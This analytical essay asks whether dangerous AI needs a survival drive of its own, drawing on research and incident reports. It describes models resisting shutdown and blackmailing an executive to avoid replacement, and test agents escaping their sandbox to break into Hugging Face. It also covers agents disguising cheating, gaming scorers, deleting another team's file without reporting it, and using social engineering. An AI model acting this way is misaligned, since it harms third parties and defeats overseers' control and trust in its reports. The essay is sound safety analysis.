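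Palisade did find more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. Both results could be right if this threat matters only when the instructions are ambiguous. Palisade's clarified instructions did not remove all resistance, and in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version of the test, they also worked less well than the instructions Rajamanoharan and Nanda wrote. Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore don't rule out a mild preference for staying on, but they conclude that this experiment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

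Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it may also have been unsure whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. It raised this question in a third of the runs where it failed to comply without an advance instruction, and in 89 percent of the smaller number where it failed after receiving one. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game, and a player might assume that the voice is part of the puzzle.

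Readers of the essay disagreed about what the reanalysis showed. One argued that the model had worked out that staying on would help it finish its task, but then gave more weight to a clear order. If so, the instrumental view was right, and people would need to give a new order for every other harmful shortcut. The researcher replied that if people can reset a model's priorities in each session, the worst long-term goals become much easier to avoid. The critic answered that a model could rediscover that staying on is useful each time it received a new goal, without carrying any drive between sessions. The two mostly agree about the experiment but disagree about whether a general instruction to put people's wishes first will still work in situations nobody anticipated.

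### Blackmail with and without a threat

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from 2025, put sixteen models in simulated companies, where they could do more harm than the thirteen models in the maths test. Each model read and sent email for an invented firm. In one scenario, it learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. In another, a rival firm asked it for confidential documents. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with a goal assigned to the model, such as promoting American interests.

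| What the model faced | Harmful act measured | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement and a conflict of goals | Blackmail | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| Replacement only | Blackmail | 86% | 78% | About 0% |
| A conflict of goals only | Leaking documents | 57% | 100% | 99% |
| Neither | Blackmail or leaking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1's results fit the instrumental view. It blackmailed the executive when its replacement would have dropped its goal, but not when the new model shared its priorities and the company's. Claude Opus 4's behaviour is harder for that view to explain, because it usually blackmailed him even when the replacement would have carried on the same work. This could be evidence of a drive, but Anthropic lists other possibilities. Some models reasoned that the company needed them, distrusted the promise that the new model had the same priorities,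 or thought badly of the executive because of his affair. Others immediately made statements such as "Self-preservation is critical".

The third row is the most relevant to whether danger requires a drive to survive. The researchers guaranteed that each model would stay in service and told it that leaking would not increase its influence in the company. All sixteen models still leaked documents in some runs, so an assigned goal was enough to produce serious harm, at least in a simulation.

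Instructions had less effect here than in the shutdown tests. In runs with both a replacement threat and a conflict of goals, explicitly telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced blackmail from 96 to 37 percent and leaking from 96 to 75 percent. The instructions forbade the harmful acts but did not rank the model's assigned goal below the company's wishes, so the conflict remained. That may be why they worked less well than Rajamanoharan and Nanda's instructions.

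A legal commentary from LawAI compares the models' reasoning to a guilty mind. It argues only that the threat of replacement, and the incentives it creates, best explain what the models did, and makes no claim about their true intentions or experience. This approach, which is again Dennett's intentional stance, explains why the threat changed the models' behaviour, but the explanation works equally well whether they wanted to survive or to keep serving the company.

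Anthropic's researchers built the scenarios to leave the model almost no harmless way to protect its goal, and they revised the prompts to make blackmail by their own models more likely. The rates are therefore very weak evidence of how often models behave this way in real workplaces. In a separate version, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was a test. This counts against the idea that it misbehaved simply because it recognised a test, although a model's statements may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

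### Playing a part

Boudry thinks the blackmail scenario gave the model strong cues about how the story should end. The emails presented its replacement as a kind of death, and colleagues lamented the coming loss. Given these cues, a program that continues text well would naturally produce a desperate attempt to stay alive.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models had behaved so badly. They concluded that safety training had mostly covered ordinary conversations, so a model acting as an agent fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from earlier text, including science fiction. In a related test, in which the model could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If the misbehavior came from the model's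 own drive, the name should not matter much.

The researchers then trained a model on documents about the values they wanted Claude to have and on invented stories about AI systems that behaved well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The drop is consistent with the model imitating AI characters in its training data, but doesn't prove it, because the same training could have weakened a drive to keep existing or taught the model to care more about other people.

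A low blackmail rate in a newer model may mean only that its developers trained for the blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations resembling the test, almost never blackmails in it, but misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The kind of training also matters. Training a model on examples of refusing temptations like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent, averaged over three tests. Adding the reasons for refusing reduced it to about 3 percent, as did training on a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas.

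In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Their main cases of covert sabotage, fraud and leaking did not involve a model trying to save itself.

Some models also protect other models, a behavior called "peer preservation" in a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026). The researchers suggest that models may be copying the human tendency to protect loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A drive for its own survival doesn't explain why a model would save a different one. The model could value the other as a useful ally, which researchers could test by making the other model useless for the task.

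### Telling a drive from a means or an imitation

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers can easily read motives into striking examples. They compare studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which looked like a new phrase, but researchers had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

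Summerfield and colleagues make the same criticism of shutdown tests. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert but also told it that another was better, nobody would conclude that the model was dangerous because it wavered between them. A model that wavers between finishing its maths problems and shutting down may be doing the same thing in a more frightening setting. They also compare models to actors, since playing a gangster convincingly doesn't mean an actor is likely to commit robbery.

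The comparison to an actor is limited because an actor's gun is fake. Boudry, like Melanie Mitchell, thinks AI systems could do harm even if they are only playing a part, and would not give today's agents unrestricted access to email or bank accounts. Summerfield and colleagues caution researchers about what they can infer, but don't dismiss the risk.

Better controls would change one feature of a situation at a time. The three explanations make different predictions about what should happen:

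| Change to the test | If it is a drive | If it is a means | If it is an imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has finished its task | Still resists | Stops resisting | Depends on how the scene reads |
| A replacement will finish the task equally well | Still resists | Stops resisting | Depends on how the scene reads |
| The facts stay the same, but the names and dramatic details go | Still resists | Still resists if the task needs it | Resists less |
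| Only a different model faces shutdown | Does not intervene | Intervenes only if it needs that model | May intervene if people in stories would |

The most convincing evidence of a drive would be a model that gave something up to keep running after finishing its task, across many plainly worded situations, when it had good reason to believe its replacement would do the job better. If it also did this under different names and roles, imitation would be a much less plausible explanation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* cites a 2026 study by Migliarini and colleagues that swaps the roles in decisions about replacing software. If a model recommends keeping the old system when it is the old system, and switching when it is the new one, the merits of the two systems can't explain the difference, but a bias in favour of whichever role it is playing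 could.

Self-preservation could also start as a means and turn into something like a drive, much as the agent trained to open chests came to value the keys themselves. The model in the grids that Arghal and colleagues built was similarly drawn to a useless key, picking it up in 67 percent of attempts when it lay on one of two equally short routes. A model that often had to stay on to finish its training tasks might likewise keep protecting itself when this no longer served any purpose.

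Existing experiments don't settle which explanation is generally right for any model. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", based on two studies in artificial settings. This grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the risk. Different explanations can also be true of different models, or of one model in different situations. Gemini's behaviour in the maths test looks mostly like confusion about its instructions, while Claude Opus 4's willingness to blackmail without an assigned goal looks more like imitation or a weak drive.

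## Does danger require a goal of the system's own?

About a decade ago, a boat-racing program steered in circles to collect points. It became a memorable example among AI researchers of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The designers had chosen to reward points, so the program had only an assigned goal, meaning one that comes from a user, a designer or a test.

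Writers who hold the biological view, such as Jaeger, tend to treat such a system as a tool. This can easily lead to the conclusion that a system with only assigned goals is safe as long as the people who assign them mean no harm.

The boat example shows a gap in this reasoning, because the designers meant no harm and still got behaviour they didn't want, though the only consequence was a lost race. In July 2026, AI agents did something similar during a test of their ability to break into computers.

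### A test with tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was a research model OpenAI did not intend to release. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions said an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

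OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Many of them bypassed these restrictions, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took private data. Some also tried to disguise their cheating.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, sent outside investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

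In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to start using the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

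Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without using the specified flaw. But a paper about the test had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly, so they did not just submit the flags. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set up this check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had. Much of their later work, including most of the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past the check. An observer who knew only that the agents wanted a high score would have expected them to submit the flags and stop. To predict the attack, the observer would also have needed to know that the agents mistakenly expected their transcripts to be checked.

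### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when most of them joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting login details or shared infrastructure | 66 |
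| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

According to the investigators, about 60 of the agents acted mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or records. OpenAI's simpler account is that the agents were looking for solutions online. The investigators' account fits better with what many of the agents believed, since a stored solution is no use to an agent that is sure its task doesn't have one. On both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test.

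OpenAI had told the systems to break in through one particular flaw, but they pursued a pass mark, which is not quite the same goal. The two goals lead to different behaviour on an impossible task. On a solvable one, they lead to much the same behaviour, just as pursuing the coin and pursuing its usual place did for the agent trained to collect a coin.

Training had probably encouraged the agents to pursue high scores. OpenAI describes one agent that had to recreate a program it could test but not read. It found a way to read the program, copied it, and received a reward. Another agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, although the site had no setting for this. It gained control of the underlying system, changed the time, and also received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during training that contributed to the research model.

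The boat-racing program could not know that its designers wanted it to finish the race, but many of the agents recognised that what they were doing was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote this themselves. One admitted it and gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it".

A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers but kept using login details it had no right to use. A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for data but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found no agent that alerted a human, and at most six that considered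 it.

### Goals that came from other agents

The agents' habit of leaving messages seems to have come from their training. In May, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't access. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note asking for it. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes this training made them more likely to improvise when they didn't have the tool.

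By July the agents were dividing up work. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget for it. The newcomer handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work from the newcomer, directly or through others.

Some agents risked or ended their own runs for the group. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run but also started the scorer, so agents pressed one another to submit early and arrange for the board to learn what happened. One agent that still had a very large budget worried about giving up its chance to pass. It had already seen its flag and thought the scorer would reject it, and it eventually agreed, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent considered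 a similar experiment but decided against it after putting the risk to its own task at more than 10 percent. Some of the agents that made these sacrifices, then, thought they had little to lose.

It is hard to say whether helping the group was an assigned goal or one of the agents' own. No user or test had asked for it, but OpenAI had rewarded cooperation in other settings. The jobs that agents gave each other are just as hard to classify. Each job came from a task that a person had set, but no person had chosen the job or wanted it done. OpenAI could not have learned what the agents were going to do just by making sure that every goal began with a human instruction.

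### The case scored by criterion

The records show fairly directly what the agents did, but we have to infer their motives from their written reasoning, which may leave out or misstate what drives their behaviour.

| Criterion | Score | What the agents did | What their written reasoning suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | High | Rarely gave up on a task, even in runs that lasted days | Many thought their task was impossible but went on looking for a way to pass |
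| Flexibility | High | Tried several ways to get a pass, and switched to Hugging Face in their hundreds once one agent had found a way in | They joined whichever effort looked most promising |
| Resource seeking | High | Collected and shared login details, internet access and administrator rights | Some wanted general abilities that would help every agent on the board |
| Self-preservation | Low | Some risked or ended their own runs | They worried about losing their chance to pass, and some thought they had already lost it |
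| Long-term aims of its own | None found | Worked mostly on the test | Their reasons were mainly about passing or helping other agents |

Persistence, flexibility and resource seeking were enough for a serious attack. The agents gathered things useful for almost any task, as the argument about instrumental goals predicts. But their training had rewarded them for breaking the rules, so they may have been repeating what had worked before rather than reasoning that these things would be useful.

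The evidence for the bottom two rows is weaker. None of the twelve searches that Wijk and colleagues ran across the full set of transcripts looked specifically for self-preservation or long-term aims. The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They noticed no case of it lying to them, but they could not rule this out.

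If the agents did lack lasting aims, that probably limited the damage. One leading agent sent others to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the programs in the test. It seemed to lose interest when they found none, although its run ended soon afterwards. When Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, some of those still running noticed that they had lost access and only waited or told the others. An agent with goals beyond the test would have had a reason to keep a hidden way back in. Goals of its own could therefore make a system more dangerous, but agents that apparently had none still did damage at Hugging Face.

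### How much the test set-up explains

The incident could still be mostly an accident of the test. OpenAI calls it an outlier that depended on a rare combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages between agents. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. It later found that the set-up and instructions it uses for its products can cut the rate of attacks on systems outside the task more than a hundredfold in this test. On this reading, calling the agents "rogue" is misleading, because they never gave up their assignment for aims of their own.

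The objection to "rogue" is a good one, because the word suggests a machine that abandons its job, and these agents caused trouble because they kept trying to do theirs after they had failed. But this makes the incident stronger evidence against the idea that assigned goals are safe.

The rest of the deflationary reading explains less than it seems to. Switching off the safeguards explains why nothing blocked the agents' actions, but not why they tried to attack anyone. Impossible tasks also turn up in ordinary work. A manager who doesn't know that a file no longer exists may ask an agent to recover it, and the agent won't have that information at the start either.

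The hundredfold drop is the best evidence that developers can control this behaviour. A drop that large would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents might never have organised anything, but a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face, which hundreds of others then used.

Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models reached real systems during security tests, after the testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against people's intentions.

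People were slow to react, too. In late June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents taking the same test, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI detected the July activity on the 19th, six days after Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

### The UK incident

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, something similar happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI gives models access to the open internet and disables some of their safety filters to find out what they can do. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog (Willison, *Incident Report*, 2026). None of the attacks succeeded, and AISI knows of no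 harm from them. Most involved Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

The tasks were again faulty. Cyber Daily, a news site, reports AISI's explanation that set-up errors had left tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards less acceptable methods. The main run lasted more than 30 hours. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that Mythos 5 failed to find a way into its simulated target and searched the internet for names connected with it. It found two unrelated developers whose details happened to match words from the test, and concluded that they were part of the exercise. It then tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that the models also created fake online identities to manipulate people.

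Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the internet access and the missing filters. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* similarly argues that people can easily set models up to attack, and that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own. The mistaken identity seems to support this, because if Mythos 5 thought it was deceiving a made-up person in an exercise, its behaviour might be weak evidence of what it would do to a real one. AISI said in August that it could not yet tell how far the agent had believed the person was made up.

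Even if Mythos 5 was mistaken about the people who used the software, the malicious code could have harmed them if the project's owner had accepted it. Such a mistake also can't explain the attack on Hugging Face, where agents often wrote that they were acting outside their task.

AISI also told Cyber Daily that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to avoid social engineering. A person given the same test would probably have assumed that limit, but the model did not. People who assign goals leave many such limits unstated, so a goal that is harmless as its author understands it can still lead an agent to attack strangers.

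### Cheating rates from model to model

Cheating is common, but its rate varies enormously between models, which suggests that working towards assigned goals as an agent is not enough to cause it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of hacking tests tried to get around the rules, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of its runs.

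The best evidence for this comes from the security company Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its figures, published in December 2026, cover 20 models and give the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

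OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. Rates also varied within the same company, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0 percent. All of these models were working as agents on goals the testers had assigned, and none of them maintains itself as a living cell does. Neither agency nor the source of the goals can therefore explain differences this large. Training is a more likely cause, given what OpenAI found when it examined how its research model had learned to cheat.

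A model that rarely cheats can still be dangerous. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at the same rate in real use, a company that gave it ten thousand tasks a day would have about 80 cases a day. How much these mattered would depend on what the agents had access to. Gray Swan's scenarios are also ordinary tasks, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had spent hours or days on problems that many of them thought were impossible.

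The scores may also partly reflect skill. A more capable model can do more of the tasks honestly, so it has less reason to cheat. To measure a model's restraint, testers would need to give it tasks that no model can do and record how often it reports failure.

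## Do AI agents hold goals steadily enough to be dangerous?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept working on their tasks for hours or days. The classic worry about AI takeover involves a system that keeps its goal for much longer. For example, the learned optimiser that Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, which behaves well until its developers can no longer change it, might have to keep the same goal through months of unrelated work.

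Some researchers doubt that AI systems will pursue goals consistently. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so that no single goal describes what they do. If that is true of AI, a very capable system that goes wrong will cause something like an industrial accident, through actions that don't fit any coherent plan.

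The disagreement is mostly about future systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. So it matters how steadily agents hold goals now, and also whether they become steadier as they become more capable.

### Effort that fades in larger tasks

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues measured how fully eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic used their abilities. They tested each model on separate parts of a job, such as estimating the height of one block, then simulated how well it would do the whole job if it used those skills fully.

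In a larger job, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once, so measuring too little was not always an oversight. But effort did not fade in every task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out a building plan about as well within a larger job as when it was a separate task, even though the environment sometimes replaced their actions with random ones and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia.

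The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that this kind of effort is a fairly stable trait. Prompting can still affect it, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better with encouragement and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

A model with a low score may still have a steady aim. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Such a model would be consistently pursuing a goal other than the one in its prompt. The tasks were also short, usually no more than about a hundred steps, so they are weak evidence about what an agent would do over several days.

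### Drift under pressure

Studies of goal drift use longer runs. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. An agent's standing instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned. News stories and emails then pushed it towards a competing goal, profit, without ordering it to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that the pressure diverted. If an agent puts 80 percent of its money into low-emission companies in a calm run and 60 percent under pressure, its drift score is 0.2.

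The four models, all from 2024, scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. The scores fell sharply when the instructions said that the assigned goal was the agent's only one. In a harder version, agents were told to pursue profit for a while, as a means to cutting emissions, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested correctly in all 240 of its runs, including some that began with 64 rounds of pursuing profit, although it sometimes failed to sell all the old shares.

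The researchers tested whether agents drift just because their instructions are far back in the text. When they filled the gap with one word repeated thousands of times, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the amount of nonsense. This suggests that agents drift by copying the pattern of their earlier behavior, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. For example, an agent told to make money first and do good with it later might just keep making money.

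Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the original pressure, these models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the fund experiments. In one of these experiments, other models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the shares GPT-4o mini had bought.

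In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal in an agent's standing instructions from profit to low emissions partway through. Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off, consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models had missed the change or ignored it. Either way, this is the kind of steadiness people should fear, because the agent kept its old goal after its instructions changed.

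A high drift score can also reflect better behavior. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents running an emergency room to put insured patients first, while patient deaths and messages from the administration pushed them to treat the sickest first. Many people would prefer an agent that drifted toward treating the sickest. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that goal drift still has no standard test, and that evaluators find it hard to tell drift from sensible adaptation, such as changing priorities when new intelligence arrives.

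### Consistent and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested Sohl-Dickstein's theory, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the team. They gave a model the same task many times and split its errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The researchers measure incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

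Suppose a shop tells three AI agents to order 20 boxes a day, and each alternates between the two amounts shown here.

| Agent | Boxes ordered | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 and 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| B | 15 and 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| C | 21 and 27 | 16 | 9 | 25 | 0.36 |
| C after an upgrade | 19 and 23 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

Agent A behaves as if it wanted 25 boxes. Agent B's orders average out to the right number, but on any given day the shop has too many boxes or too few.

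Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. For the exam questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more random their errors were. Among attempts at the same question, errors were also more random in the longer ones, though accuracy was about the same, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Yet when the researchers allowed models more reasoning, the random share of errors fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that an attempt is going badly.

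Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew, the random share of their errors fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, networks learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks were better at both heading for that point and keeping a steady course, but the first ability improved faster with size.

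Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems doing complex tasks will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't serve any stable goal. They make an important exception for systems trained with a badly chosen reward. They believe none of their tasks involved such a reward, and they worry that if one did, consistent error would come to dominate as models improved. The attack on Hugging Face may fall under this exception, because OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for getting around the rules.

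A rising random share doesn't show that a model has become more erratic. In the last row of the table, the upgrade made agent C's orders less scattered and much more accurate, but its random share more than doubled because its bias fell even faster. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed Hägele and colleagues' raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend.

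Inferring goals from errors, even consistent ones, is also risky. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that AI models were consistently overconfident in their forecasts of scientific advances and consistently predicted that the advances would come later than they did, but this does not imply that the models want science to slow down.

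A large random share of error doesn't rule out a goal either. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If each of those runs scores 1 and every other run scores 0, the average is 9/43 and the random share of the error is 34/43, or 79 percent. By this measure the misbehaviour was mostly random, but the main run lasted more than 30 hours, and the model made a sustained attempt to get malicious code into a stranger's project. The measure compares runs with one another, so it can't detect how steadily an agent pursues something within a run.

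### The same question twenty times

Graham and colleagues also designed their own test. They argue that a coherent system may answer a question differently each time because the question is ambiguous or because the system has no preference among the answers, as a person might name a different restaurant each time someone asks where to eat. So they wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, and asked each model every question 20 times. One question asked what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. Another AI model then sorted the answers into positions that nobody could sincerely hold at the same time.

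Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 is perfect consistency. Models that researchers had trained on narrow sets of bad examples were much less consistent. One trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions and gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was.

AI safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for dangerous systems. Graham and colleagues doubt that a model with no stable identity is a good stand-in for a system that coherently pursues a bad goal. That weakens some of the laboratory evidence about misaligned systems, but it doesn't show that real misalignment would be incoherent. The researchers also trained two other models on politically slanted answers. Consistency returned to normal when they mixed ordinary examples into the training, so the incoherence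 may be a side effect of how researchers build these models.

The ordinary models' good scores are only weak evidence about their goals. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and say that passing it doesn't prove a model coherent. The test also measures what models say in short answers, and they cite a 2026 study in which Zhou and Ackerman could not predict a model's behaviour in real work from its stated preferences. A model could reject copying itself in all 20 answers and still copy itself a day into a difficult job.

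### Agents at work inside AI companies

The best evidence about long-term aims in real use comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which covers the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had internally in February and March 2026. METR's summary of the findings, *Progress Report* (2026), states that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

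METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission). But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. They were noticeably weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves than at engineering.

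This is evidence that agents in early 2026 were not yet carrying out long schemes. METR relied on public reports, incidents that companies disclosed and its own tests, so it could have missed an agent that hid well, though agents that are bad at stealth are less likely to go unnoticed. The finding is already old for this field. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

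Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and another model. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context, and judges it very unlikely that either model has severe pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. This is somewhat reassuring, because a goal that lasted across tasks would presumably be pervasive. But Anthropic was judging its own models, and it acknowledges that they may recognise tests more often than it believes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, provides an outside check, but it is based only on the text of Anthropic's report.

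### How long a goal has to last

Instability is a serious obstacle to a long scheme. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance each hour of losing track of its goal, and nothing reminds it. The chance that it is still pursuing the goal is 79 percent after a day and less than one in a thousand after 30 days. Such an agent is very unlikely to spend a year gaining control of a power grid, but it has plenty of time to break into a company.

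An agent that rereads its goal from a file every hour can recover from a lapse, and it can leave the file for a successor. Menon and colleagues found that several models adopted a course of action from a weaker model's record, which suggests that an aim can pass between agents even when nobody intends it to. The agents that assigned work to one another in July 2026 passed aims along on a much larger scale. Investigators who examine one agent at a time may find that no single agent held the aim for long, even if it persisted across the group.

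Groups can also average out individual errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the random part of the error fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the consistent part stayed the same. They note that this is often impractical in the real world, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again. Agents that compare plans before acting could still get some of the benefit. In an attack, one success may also be enough. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of finding a way into a system, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 agents working independently will succeed, and that agent can tell the rest.

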